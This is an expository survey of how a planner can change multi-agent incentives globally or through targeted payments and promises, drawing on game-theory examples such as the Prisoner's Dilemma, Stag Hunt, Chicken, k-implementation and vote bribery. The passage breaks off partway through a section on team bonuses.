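# Changing other agents' incentives: global and targeted intervention in multi-agent systems

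## What it means to change other agents' incentives, globally or one at a time

In game theory and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses between actions and does better or worse depending on the result, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. When agents interact, the result for each depends partly on what the others choose, so a group of sensible agents can end up with an outcome none of them likes. An outside party may then want to change how the group behaves while leaving the choices to the agents. It can change what agents gain or lose from each action, or what they know when they choose. Economists call this party a planner, whether it is a government setting a fuel tax or an engineer adjusting the rewards of a team of robots.

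Global intervention changes the rewards or information of all the agents, while targeted intervention changes those of one or a few and relies on their effect on the rest. The appeal of targeting is mostly practical. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of autonomous vehicles merging onto a highway. Nobody can send specific instructions to all of them at once, but a single vehicle that yields at the right moment may be enough for the vehicles around it to coordinate. Whether it is enough depends on how the others respond, which depends on their payoffs.

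### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each combination of actions is for each agent. In the three games below, two agents each choose once, simultaneously, between cooperating and defecting. Each cell lists the payoff of the agent choosing the row, then that of the agent choosing the column.

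| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses these numbers to introduce a study of learners, programs that adjust their strategy based on the rewards they receive. The same three tables appear in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), where a planner hands out extra rewards and punishments. The games are named after stories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects can each betray the other for a lighter sentence. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either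 can catch a hare alone. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and cooperating means swerving.

An agent's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is the best reply either way, so it is a dominant strategy. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in such games, distinguishes strict dominance, where an action gives a higher payoff whatever the others do, from weak dominance, where it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. The other two games have no dominant strategy. In the Stag Hunt the best reply is to do what the partner does, and in Chicken it is to do the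 opposite.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has just one, mutual defection, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. The Stag Hunt has two in which the agents choose without randomising: both cooperate, or both defect. Chicken also has two, and in each of them one agent cooperates while the other exploits it. (Both games have a further equilibrium in which each agent cooperates with probability one half. At exactly that probability the partner is indifferent between its two actions.)

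In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but the agents can still get stuck at mutual defection, with each correctly expecting the other to defect. A planner may therefore want unique implementation, which means setting incentives so that the desired behaviour is the only equilibrium.

### Greed and fear

All three games are social dilemmas, in which each agent has some reason to act in a way that leaves the group worse off. The formal definition uses four payoffs: R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; T, the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator; and S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. Baumann and colleagues list the conditions: R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S. The condition on 2R excludes games in which two agents would do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

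The last condition covers two separate reasons to defect, greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the gain an agent gets by defecting against a partner who cooperates. Fear is P − S, the loss it avoids by defecting against a partner who defects. The table also shows welfare, the sum of all agents' payoffs, before any planner has spent anything.

| | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without randomising | Welfare if two, one or no agents cooperate |
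|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | Both defect | 6, 4, 2 |
| Stag Hunt | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate; both defect | 8, 3, 2 |
| Chicken | 1 | −1 | One cooperates, the other defects (either way round) | 6, 5, 0 |

If greed and fear are both negative, cooperating is dominant and there is no dilemma. Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, call such a game "harmony". In theory, then, a planner who wants two agents to cooperate only has to push greed and fear below zero for both of them, even if the agents are unequal. For unequal agents, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the same conditions for a dilemma with separate payoffs for each agent, and requires that both have the greed motive or that both have the fear motive.

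"Greed" and "fear" here refer to differences between payoffs. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) state in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* that they mean nothing psychological by the terms. They also distinguish the two because greed and fear had quite different effects on cooperation in their simulations of agents that copy successful neighbours on a network. Some temporary changes in one or the other had effects that lasted after the changes were fully reversed. Classical theory, by contrast, treats every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma alike, however large greed and fear are.

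### Complements and substitutes

The effect of a targeted intervention depends on whether other agents respond to a change in one agent's behaviour by moving in the same direction or the opposite one. Actions are strategic complements if more effort by one agent makes the others want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes them want to do less. For agents with just two actions, a lower and a higher one, *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (2026) defines these terms by an agent's gain from choosing the higher action rather than the lower one. The game has complements if a neighbour's switch to the higher action never reduces that gain, and substitutes if the switch never increases it.

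This information can be calculated from greed and fear. With cooperation as the higher action, an agent's gain from cooperating is R − T when its partner cooperates and S − P when its partner defects. The partner's switch from defection to cooperation therefore changes the gain by (R − T) − (S − P), which is fear minus greed. The change is +2 in the Stag Hunt, −2 in Chicken and 0 in this Prisoner's Dilemma, where the partner's choice does not affect how much an agent gains by defecting.

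Now let a planner pay the row agent 1.5 for cooperating and leave the column agent alone. Since 1.5 is larger than either greed or fear in any of the three games, cooperating becomes dominant for the row agent in all of them. What the column agent does next differs completely:

- In the Stag Hunt its best reply to a partner who is sure to cooperate is to cooperate too. One payment has made mutual cooperation the only equilibrium.
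- In the Prisoner's Dilemma it goes on defecting, exactly as before. The planner has bought the cooperation of one agent and nothing more.
- In Chicken it defects because the row agent now cooperates. The result was an equilibrium already, so the planner has paid only to settle which of the two gives way.

Paying both agents 1.5 produces mutual cooperation in all three games. In the Stag Hunt, this costs twice as much as paying one agent, which produces the same behaviour. In the other two games, both agents must be paid for cooperating, because neither will cooperate just because the other does.

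The same logic applies to agents that choose how much effort to make. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017) studies agents whose best reply is a standalone incentive, b, plus β times the sum of their neighbours' efforts, weighted by the strength of each link. Efforts are complements if β is positive and substitutes if it is negative. Suppose two agents each have b = 1 and share a link of strength 1. If β is one half, both make an effort of 2 in equilibrium. Raising one agent's b to 2 increases its effort to about 3.3. Its neighbour's effort also rises, to about 2.7, even though the neighbour's b hasn't changed, and this adds to the effect of the intervention. If β is minus one half, both start at about 0.67, and the same change raises the first agent's effort to 2 but lowers its neighbour's to 0, which offsets part of the gain.

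### The planner's instruments

The obvious tools are payments, which raise the payoff of an agent that does what the planner wants, and penalties, which lower the payoff of one that does not. The planner can also take from one agent what it gives to another, so that the extra rewards and punishments add up to zero. Baumann and colleagues call this the "revenue-neutral" case. Agents can arrange similar transfers among themselves. In the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested, players pay each other depending on what each does, and the payments create no new payoff in total.

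Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma at a size of 1.5, the three tools look like this (where one agent cooperates, its payoff comes first):

| | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Payment to each cooperator | 4.5, 4.5 | 1.5, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Penalty on each defector | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Transfer from a lone defector to a lone cooperator | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

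Greed and fear are both −0.5 under all three, so an agent has the same reason to cooperate under each. But once both agents cooperate, the payment costs the planner 3 every time they play, whereas the penalty and the transfer are never triggered. A promise of payment can also work at no cost if the planner attaches it to a case that does not arise. More generally, Baumann and colleagues point out that rewarding cooperation is cheaper than punishing defection only while cooperation is rarer than defection.

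Redistribution can only move payoff between the agents. Unlike payments and penalties, it cannot make both agents better off in one cell of the table or both worse off in another.

A planner who cannot change agents' payoffs can still influence their behaviour through information. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) describes a designer who influences players only by committing in advance to a way of informing them about some fact that affects their payoffs. Suppose two agents do not know whether they are in the Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if both think the Stag Hunt is at least as likely as the Prisoner's Dilemma. What the planner reveals about the game can therefore move them into or out of cooperation.

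The remaining instrument is guidance, where the planner gives an agent an additional goal or a signal about how to act. Liu and colleagues guide a single member of a team that already shares a task, so the purpose is to steer the team towards one of several equilibria that serve the task equally well.

### Three meanings of "global" and "targeted"

The literature uses these words in at least three senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

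Liu and colleagues call an intervention global if all agents receive the planner's signal and targeted if only one does. They formalize this distinction with influence diagrams, which are graphs of the agents' decisions, information and payoffs. Unless otherwise noted, the terms have the same meaning below, except that a targeted intervention may reach a few chosen agents and either kind may use payments as well as signals.

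Galeotti and colleagues use "targeting" in a different sense, to mean changing individuals' incentives by different amounts rather than treating everyone alike. Their planner may change the incentives of everyone in the network and looks for the best amount for each individual. Spreading the intervention out uses less of the budget because the cost is the sum of the squared changes. Moving two agents by 1 each costs 2, while moving a single agent by 2 costs 4. The best targeted policy can therefore easily change everyone's incentives.

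The third use concerns what the planner looks at before acting. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 agents on a square grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Under the global rule, the planner pays all cooperators when the number of cooperators in the population falls below a threshold. Under the local rule, the planner pays a cooperator when too few of its neighbours cooperate. Any cooperator on the grid can qualify under either rule, and all who qualify receive the same amount. The planner may therefore pay thousands of agents under a "local" rule, so results from such a rule are not evidence that paying one agent would have been enough.

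A scheme can be global in the information it uses but targeted in the agents it acts on. For example, a planner might study an entire network to find the one agent worth paying.

### Cooperation, welfare and cost

Planners usually want cooperation because it makes the group better off, but the rate of cooperation doesn't measure welfare or the planner's cost. For example, the targeted payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma brings cooperation to only half its maximum, yet it raises the two agents' combined payoff from 2 to 5.5. The payment costs the planner 1.5, which leaves a net total of 4.

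Whether to subtract it depends partly on what kind of spending it is. Some payments are pure transfers, in which the agent gains exactly what the planner gives up. Others use something up on the way, through administration, monitoring or waste. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, capture this with an efficiency a: the planner spends θ on a cooperator, whose payoff rises by aθ. One of their games is the Donation Game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that its partner receives a larger amount b. With i cooperators in the population, welfare net of the planner's spending works out as

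i × (b − c + (a − 1)θ).

At a = 1, the payment drops out of the formula if a unit in the planner's hands counts the same as a unit in an agent's. The payment can still raise welfare by making more agents cooperate.

Lower efficiency reduces the net gain from cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, raising both cooperators' payoffs by 1.5 gives them 9 in total. At a = 1 the planner spends 3 to do this, which leaves 6, the ordinary value of mutual cooperation. At a = 0.5 it spends 6, which leaves 3. Below an efficiency of about 0.43, the net value is less than 2, the total from mutual defection, so the planner would have done better to let the two agents defect, even though its intervention produces full cooperation.

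Nguyen and colleagues noted in the 2025 paper that at efficiencies above 1, net welfare grows without limit as the planner spends more. Net welfare then no longer tracks cooperation, because handing out money would raise it whatever the agents did.

In the 2026 model, the planner spends θ to lower a defector's payoff by âθ, where â is the efficiency of punishment, and nobody receives what the defector loses. Each agent that keeps defecting therefore reduces net welfare by (1 + â)θ, so punishment does little harm when few agents defect and a great deal when many do. If the planner instead collected and kept a fine, its gain would offset the defector's loss.

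Han, Duong and Perc (2024) show in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* that cooperation can rise across a whole population while welfare falls. They modelled 50 agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and tend to imitate whoever is doing better. With rewards at an efficiency of 0.7, net welfare was highest at a moderate reward that got only about half of the population to cooperate. Larger rewards increased cooperation but reduced welfare. Equally efficient rewards and punishments produced the same level of cooperation, but rewards kept net welfare positive over a much wider range of settings, and punishment did so only at an efficiency above 2. These results come from one model of imitation and one set of payoffs, though Han and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the strength of imitation and the severity of the dilemma.

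Definitions of welfare also differ. Baumann and colleagues have the planner maximise the sum of the agents' original payoffs, excluding the extra rewards, and treat the cost of those rewards as a separate term. Galeotti and colleagues sum the agents' equilibrium payoffs and give the planner a fixed budget, but don't subtract what it spends. Nguyen and colleagues subtract all of the planner's spending. If mutual cooperation is bought with payments of 1.5 each at an efficiency of 0.5, the agents' original payoffs sum to 6, the amounts they receive sum to 9, and the total net of the planner's spending is 3.

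## Two players and an outsider who promises payments

A promise of payment can change behaviour even if the planner never has to pay. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) works out what a planner can achieve with promises alone. The planner can only promise each agent a payment of zero or more for each outcome, meaning each combination of the agents' actions. It cannot change the rules of the game, forbid any action or take money from anyone. Such a planner could be a network manager who cannot rewrite the protocol the computers use, or a broker who wants to influence sales at somebody else's auction.

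For this to work, the agents must believe that the planner will pay, and the planner must be able to see what each agent did. Beyond this, Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that no agent uses a strategy that another of its strategies weakly dominates. The agents need not expect an equilibrium or think about each other. A set of promises "implements" an outcome if that outcome is the only one left once every agent has discarded its dominated strategies. The most the planner may then have to pay is written k.

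### Two agents and two service providers

Monderer and Tennenholtz begin with two agents who must each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, such as two machines or two communication lines. An agent that has the fast provider to itself gets 6, and one that has the slow provider to itself gets 4. If both choose the same provider, it runs at half speed and each gets half as much.

Each agent wants to do the opposite of the other. There are two equilibria without randomising, one for each way of splitting up, and both give the agents a total of 10. But the agents have no way of telling which one to play. In a third equilibrium, each chooses the fast provider with probability 0.8, so they collide 68% of the time and get only 3.6 each on average.

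The planner now promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. The payoffs in the table include these payments, with agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

Fast is now dominant for agent 1, which gets 13 rather than 4 if agent 2 chooses fast, and 6 rather than 2 if agent 2 chooses slow. Slow is dominant for agent 2, which gets 4 rather than 3 if agent 1 chooses fast, and 12 rather than 6 if agent 1 chooses slow. So agent 1 chooses fast, agent 2 chooses slow, and the planner owes nothing because it promised money only for collisions.

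The promises insure each agent against an outcome that doesn't occur, so the outsider pays nothing. They could also be smaller. Agent 1 loses 1 by staying on the fast provider when agent 2 is there too, and agent 2 loses 4 by staying on the slow one when agent 1 is there, so promises of just over 1 to agent 1 and just over 4 to agent 2 would be enough.

The promise to agent 1 is enough by itself if agent 2 knows about it. Fast is still dominant for agent 1. Agent 2 no longer has a dominant strategy, but it can work out that agent 1 will choose the fast provider, so its best reply is the slow one. This requires agent 2 to take one step of reasoning about agent 1, which it didn't need to do with both promises.

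If agent 2 doesn't take that step and also chooses fast, the planner owes agent 1 the full 10. Monderer and Tennenholtz measure cost by the worst case among the surviving outcomes, so the lone promise costs 10 and the pair costs nothing. Cutting the lone promise to just over 1 removes most of this risk.

### The price of an outcome

For a game with finitely many strategies, at least two per agent, Monderer and Tennenholtz give an exact formula for the cheapest way to implement a single outcome z:

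k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

Here zᵢ is what agent i does in the target outcome, z₋ᵢ is what the other agents do, and Uᵢ is agent i's payoff without any promises. The bracketed term is what agent i would gain by switching to xᵢ while the others stick to the target. The planner finds the largest such gain for each agent and adds these gains up.

This is the least the planner can pay. To make zᵢ dominant, it must make zᵢ at least as good as every alternative when the others play their part, so in the target outcome it has to cover whatever agent i could gain by deviating. It must also make zᵢ attractive when the others do something else. That may take very large promises, but they apply to outcomes that do not occur, so they do not add to what the planner pays.

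The price is therefore zero exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. In the provider game, it costs nothing to have the agents use different providers, whichever agent gets the fast one. Putting both on the fast provider costs 2, since each would gain 1 by switching, and putting both on the slow one costs 8.

*Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) applies the formula to a city that wants a robotaxi company and a transit operator to run their services in the way that is best overall. The payment is what the robotaxi company could gain by changing its prices and routes while transit frequencies stay the same, plus what the transit operator could gain by changing its frequencies while taxi prices and routes stay the same.

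The usual approach is to try different taxes and subsidies and predict the equilibrium each would produce, which is difficult when there may be several equilibria. Li and colleagues avoid this step, but they still have to solve a large optimisation problem for each operator, because passengers switch between services and the taxis add to congestion. An upper limit on what an operator could gain is enough, since a payment of that size is sure to work. In a case study of Manhattan, they obtained tight limits on the payment and found that the main source of conflict between the operators' interests and the city's changed with the level of congestion.

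### One promise or two

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, the price of mutual cooperation is the sum of the two agents' greed, T − R, counting negative greed as zero. Fear doesn't add to the price because the planner can overcome it by promising to pay an agent that cooperates alone, and that payment never comes due if both cooperate.

If the planner makes promises to both agents, it can secure mutual cooperation in all three games:

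- In the Prisoner's Dilemma it promises each agent 1 if both cooperate and 2 if that agent cooperates alone. Both cooperate and the planner pays 2 in total.
- In the Stag Hunt it promises each agent 1.5 for cooperating alone. Both cooperate and it pays nothing.
- In Chicken it promises each agent 1 if both cooperate. An agent already prefers to cooperate if its partner defects, so no other promise is necessary. Both cooperate and it pays 2 in total.

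*Manipulation in Games* (Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues, 2007) tells the Prisoner's Dilemma case as a gangster story with the same payoffs. The police have arrested two of Al Capone's men, and each man's payoff is the number of years he saves from a four-year sentence. Capone promises each man money worth one year in prison if both stay silent, and two years if he stays silent while the other betrays him. Both then stay silent and save six years between them instead of two. Capone pays them money worth two years in total, so his clan is two years better off.

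A payment of exactly 1 for mutual cooperation leaves an agent indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its partner cooperates. Cooperation is then only weakly dominant, and one agent cooperating alone is still a Nash equilibrium. To make mutual cooperation the only equilibrium, the planner has to pay each agent slightly more than 1. The same applies in Chicken. The Stag Hunt has no such tie, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium even though the planner ends up paying nothing.

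Now suppose the planner makes promises only to the row agent, and the column agent knows about them.

In the Stag Hunt, the planner promises the row agent 1.5 if it cooperates and the column agent defects. Cooperation becomes dominant for the row agent, because cooperating gets it 4 rather than 3 if its partner cooperates and 1.5 rather than 1 if its partner defects. The column agent then cooperates too, as it did when the planner paid the row agent 1.5 unconditionally, but this time the planner pays nothing.

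In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner promises the row agent 1 if it cooperates alone and 2 if both agents cooperate. The row agent cooperates, the column agent keeps defecting, and the planner pays 1. Excluding the planner's payments, the agents' payoffs sum to 4, compared with 2 without intervention and 6 if the planner makes promises to both. The row agent gets 0 from the game plus the payment of 1, the same total as under mutual defection. The whole gain goes to the column agent, whose payoff rises from 1 to 4 although the planner promised it nothing.

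In Chicken, the planner can promise the row agent 1.5 if both agents cooperate. Cooperation then becomes dominant for the row agent, so the column agent defects, and the row agent gets 1 while the column agent gets 4. If the planner instead promises the row agent 1.5 if both defect, defection becomes dominant for the row agent, the column agent cooperates, and the payoffs are reversed. Either promise prevents mutual defection, and the planner pays nothing in both cases.

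| | Promises to both: result | Planner pays | Promises to one: result | Planner pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate, total 6 | 2 | One cooperates, total 4 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | Both cooperate, total 8 | 0 | Both cooperate, total 8 | 0 |
| Chicken | Both cooperate, total 6 | 2 | One cooperates, total 5 | 0 |

The totals in the table are the agents' payoffs before transfers. In Chicken, whether one promise or two is better depends on how the planner counts its spending. If the payments are pure transfers, mutual cooperation has the higher total, 6 against 5. If less than two thirds of each unit the planner spends reaches the agents, welfare net of that spending is higher with a single promise, which produces its outcome without any payment.

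Promises to one agent therefore secure mutual cooperation when the other agent has fear but no greed. Such an agent defects only because it expects its partner to defect, and a credible promise to the partner removes that expectation. An agent with greed defects either because its partner cooperates or regardless of what its partner does, so ensuring that the partner cooperates doesn't stop it from defecting.

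If the agents differ, it matters which one the planner pays. Suppose the row agent has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the column agent those of the Stag Hunt. Without intervention, both defect. If the planner promises payments to the row agent, it pays 1 to offset that agent's greed, and the column agent then cooperates without being paid. The payoffs before transfers sum to 7. If the planner promises payments to the column agent instead, it also pays 1, but the row agent defects against its cooperating partner and the payoffs sum to only 4. The planner should therefore pay the greedy agent, because the fearful one will then cooperate too. Similarly, an employer can pay one team member enough to guarantee their effort, so that the others can rely on it.

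Eidenbenz and colleagues measure the value of such interventions by their "leverage", which is the agents' total payoff in the new outcome, minus the planner's payments, minus the highest total the agents could have reached originally without using dominated strategies. This works well for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where leverage is 6 − 2 − 2 = 2. In the Stag Hunt, leverage is zero because neither action is dominated and the agents might have cooperated anyway. It is zero even if the agents were stuck at mutual defection and the planner raised their total from 2 to 8 without paying anything.

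### A planner with a stake in the game

The party making the promises may also be one of the players. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who announces both what it will do and what it will pay others for each outcome. If there is one other agent and the leader commits to a definite action, the leader has to pay exactly what that agent could gain by deviating. This is the same quantity as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, but for one agent.

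The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much the planner's own interests matter. If the leader commits to cooperating and pays the other agent 1 to do the same, it keeps 3 − 1 = 2 and the two agents' payoffs sum to 6. If it instead commits to defecting and pays the other agent 1 to cooperate, it keeps 4 − 1 = 3, the other agent gets 1, and the payoffs sum to only 4. A self-interested leader therefore chooses the second option, even though total welfare is lower.

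Payments from a neutral outsider and payments from a participant are therefore different problems. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) also distinguishes outside subsidies from payments that the players choose and finance themselves. A player will promise a payment only if it is worthwhile for them, whereas Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the planner wants the outcome and ask how little the planner can pay to get it.

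### Belief, mistakes and private information

A promise that costs the planner nothing works only if the planner has a reputation for paying. If agent 1 in the provider game doubts that it would receive the money after a collision, fast is no longer dominant and the agents face their original problem again. So a planner without the means to pay can't expect large promises to have much effect, even if it would never have to keep them.

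The planner also has to pay when agents make mistakes. Suppose it has promised the row agent in the Stag Hunt 1.5 for cooperating alone, and the column agent defects by accident one time in twenty. The planner then pays only 0.075 per game on average. If it had promised 100 to be safe, it would pay 5 per game, which is more than either agent earns. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention such failures as an open problem.

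The paper also mentions collusion. In its example, with the promises of 10, the two agents receive 13 + 3 = 16 in total if both choose the fast provider, compared with 10 if they split up. Two agents who could agree to share the money would therefore both choose the fast provider on purpose. With a promise of just over 1, they would receive only a little over 7 by doing so, less than they get by splitting up. Small promises thus protect the planner against both mistakes and collusion, although they leave less room for error about the agents' payoffs.

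The planner must know those payoffs to use the formula, as Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) state in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*, unless it can learn by trial what to pay. If an agent has private information about the game, there may be no payments that make the desired behaviour dominant. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which an agent should choose "up" in one situation and "down" in another, and only the agent knows which situation it is in. Making "up" dominant in the first situation requires promising at least 7 more for "up" than for "down", while making "down" dominant in the second requires promising at least 1 more for "down" than for "up". The planner sees only the action, so it must offer the same payments in both situations, and no payments satisfy both conditions. Yet the desired behaviour is already an equilibrium, so the planner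 could implement it at no cost if it knew the situation.

A planner that wants the agents to randomise has a similar problem, because it sees their actions but not the probabilities behind them. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's solution, the planner does the randomising and sends each agent a private recommendation, backed by promises of payment.

### When several outcomes will do

Planners can often accept any of several outcomes. A network manager, for example, may only want the two agents to avoid colliding and not care who gets the fast provider. This flexibility can save a lot of money. In a game that Eidenbenz and colleagues constructed for the 2011 article, each of four acceptable outcomes costs 11 to implement by itself, but the planner can confine the agents to those four for 2.

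Finding the cheapest promises is much harder in this case. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, illustrate the choices involved with a small game:

| | t₁ | t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| s₂ | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| s₃ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The planner wants the row agent to choose s₁ or s₃ and the column agent to choose t₁. It can eliminate s₂ by promising the row agent 1 for the outcome (s₁, t₁), which makes s₁ at least as good as s₂ in both columns and better in one. The column agent is indifferent between its two actions, so a promise of 0.1 is enough to make it prefer t₁. Attaching this promise to (s₁, t₁) would bring the total cost to 1.1, because the planner would have to pay it. The planner can instead attach it to (s₂, t₁), which still gives the column agent a reason to prefer t₁. The row agent never chooses s₂, so the planner never pays the 0.1 and the total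 cost is 1.

In a larger game, the planner must choose an acceptable strategy to dominate each unwanted one. These choices depend on each other, because whether a promise costs anything depends on which outcomes the other promises have eliminated. With ten unwanted and five acceptable strategies, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, ways to make these choices for just one agent.

Monderer and Tennenholtz claimed to prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. They also offered a fast method for a restricted version, where every acceptable strategy must remain undominated. Eidenbenz and colleagues found errors in both. The proof translated logical formulas into games and depended on cheap promises being possible only when the formula could be true, but they can be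 possible for other formulas too. The method for the restricted version sometimes overpays, and in one example it gives a cost of 5 when 3 is enough. Eidenbenz and colleagues could not repair the proof, so they only conjectured that both versions are hard.

Chen and colleagues settled both questions by proving that the general problem is NP-hard even with two agents and a budget of zero, and that the restricted version is also NP-hard with two agents. The general problem remains hard even when each agent has only two strategies, provided there are many agents and each one's payoff depends on three others.

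They also generalised the result that equilibria are free. A planner can keep each agent within a chosen set of acceptable strategies at no cost if, for every strategy outside an agent's set, some strategy inside does at least as well whenever the others stay within theirs. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could describe self-sustaining moral norms. The planner can check the condition quickly for any given sets. But when the sets fail, some smaller selection from them may still pass, and there can be an enormous number of selections to try.

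None of this is a serious obstacle in games as small as the Stag Hunt, and the price of a single outcome is easy to calculate from any payoff table. In a large game, a planner can pick one good outcome and pay its price, but may pay far more than necessary.

### Promises that leave the agents worse off

A planner can bring about a bad equilibrium without paying anything, just as it can a good one. In the Stag Hunt, a hostile planner can promise the row agent 1.5 for defecting on a cooperator. Defection becomes dominant for the row agent, which now gets 4.5 rather than 4 by defecting when its partner cooperates. The column agent sees this and defects too, so the planner owes nothing. If the agents had been cooperating, their total falls from 8 to 2. When a pair of agents has fear but no greed, a planner can help or harm them equally easily with a single promise.

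Eidenbenz and colleagues give a similar example in the 2007 paper. They add a third option to the gangsters' dilemma, confessing to the bank robbery. If either man confesses, the police have enough evidence to imprison both for four years. The police chief promises each man a two-year reduction if he confesses while the other betrays him. If he confesses while the other stays silent, the chief promises him freedom and a share of the loot that he values as much as avoiding a year in prison. Confessing is now weakly dominant. Both men confess, so neither promise applies and both serve four years. Without the promises, they would have betrayed each other and served three years.

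*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows how an outsider with money at stake can exploit this in a vote. Three neighbours own a green area together, and a developer offers to buy it at a very low price. Each would lose, say, $10,000 from the sale, which goes ahead if at least two vote for it. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive.

A neighbour whose vote makes no difference gains a penny by voting yes, and one whose vote is decisive gets full compensation plus the penny. Voting yes is therefore dominant, so all three do it. Because no single vote is decisive when all three vote yes, the developer gets the land for three cents in bribes, and the neighbours lose $30,000 between them. If the sale is worth less than $30,000 to the developer, it lowers the combined payoff of the neighbours and the developer.

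This is so cheap under the price formula because a unanimous yes is already an equilibrium, though an odd one. Nobody can stop the sale by changing a single vote. The developer would have to pay $10,000 if one person with the same preferences owned the land, and $30,000 if the sale needed all three votes, because every yes would then be decisive.

Targeting only two of the neighbours would be a mistake for this developer. The third would vote no, so both bribed votes would be decisive and the bribes would cost just over $20,000. Bribing all three is almost free because each bribed vote makes the others less important. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, a promise to a second agent adds nothing once the first is sure to cooperate.

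Dal Bó also examines what can protect a committee against such offers. The voters may be able to make binding agreements with one another, or they may suffer personally for voting the wrong way whatever the result, for example because their constituents are watching. The outsider may also be unable to tell which votes were decisive. According to the abstract of the version published in 2007, the ability to reward decisive votes differently is a key condition for manipulating a committee for free. A secret ballot removes this ability, but it also hides the votes from constituents. Dal Bó therefore recommends secrecy where voters care mainly about the result, as in general elections, and finds that open voting may be better in legislatures.

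## A team paid only if the whole project succeeds

A planner can pay agents for their actions only if it can see those actions. An employer often sees only the result of a team's work, such as whether a product launched on time, and can't tell who contributed. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) showed that the cheapest way for such an employer to make sure that everyone works may be to pay identical workers different bonuses for the same effort.

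In Winter's model, each worker has one task. A worker who makes an effort completes it for certain, at a cost of c. One who shirks bears no cost and still completes it with probability p. The project succeeds only if every task is completed. The planner promises each worker a bonus if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and it cannot fine anyone. The workers know all the bonuses and decide simultaneously whether to make an effort.

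### Bonuses for two workers

*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) works through the case of two workers. Let c = 1 and p = ½. The project then succeeds with probability 1 if both work, ½ if one works and ¼ if neither does.

If worker 2 works, worker 1's effort raises the chance of success from ½ to 1. With a bonus of b, this is worth b/2, which covers the cost of effort if b is at least 2. If worker 2 shirks, worker 1's effort raises the chance only from ¼ to ½, which is worth b/4, so the bonus has to be at least 4. The two efforts are therefore strategic complements.

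If working counts as cooperating and both workers get the same bonus b, greed is 1 − b/2 and fear is 1 − b/4. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when b is between 4/3 and 2, and a Stag Hunt when b is between 2 and 4. Working is dominant when b is above 4.

The planner has three obvious options. (At exactly these amounts a worker is indifferent, so in practice each bonus has to be slightly higher.)

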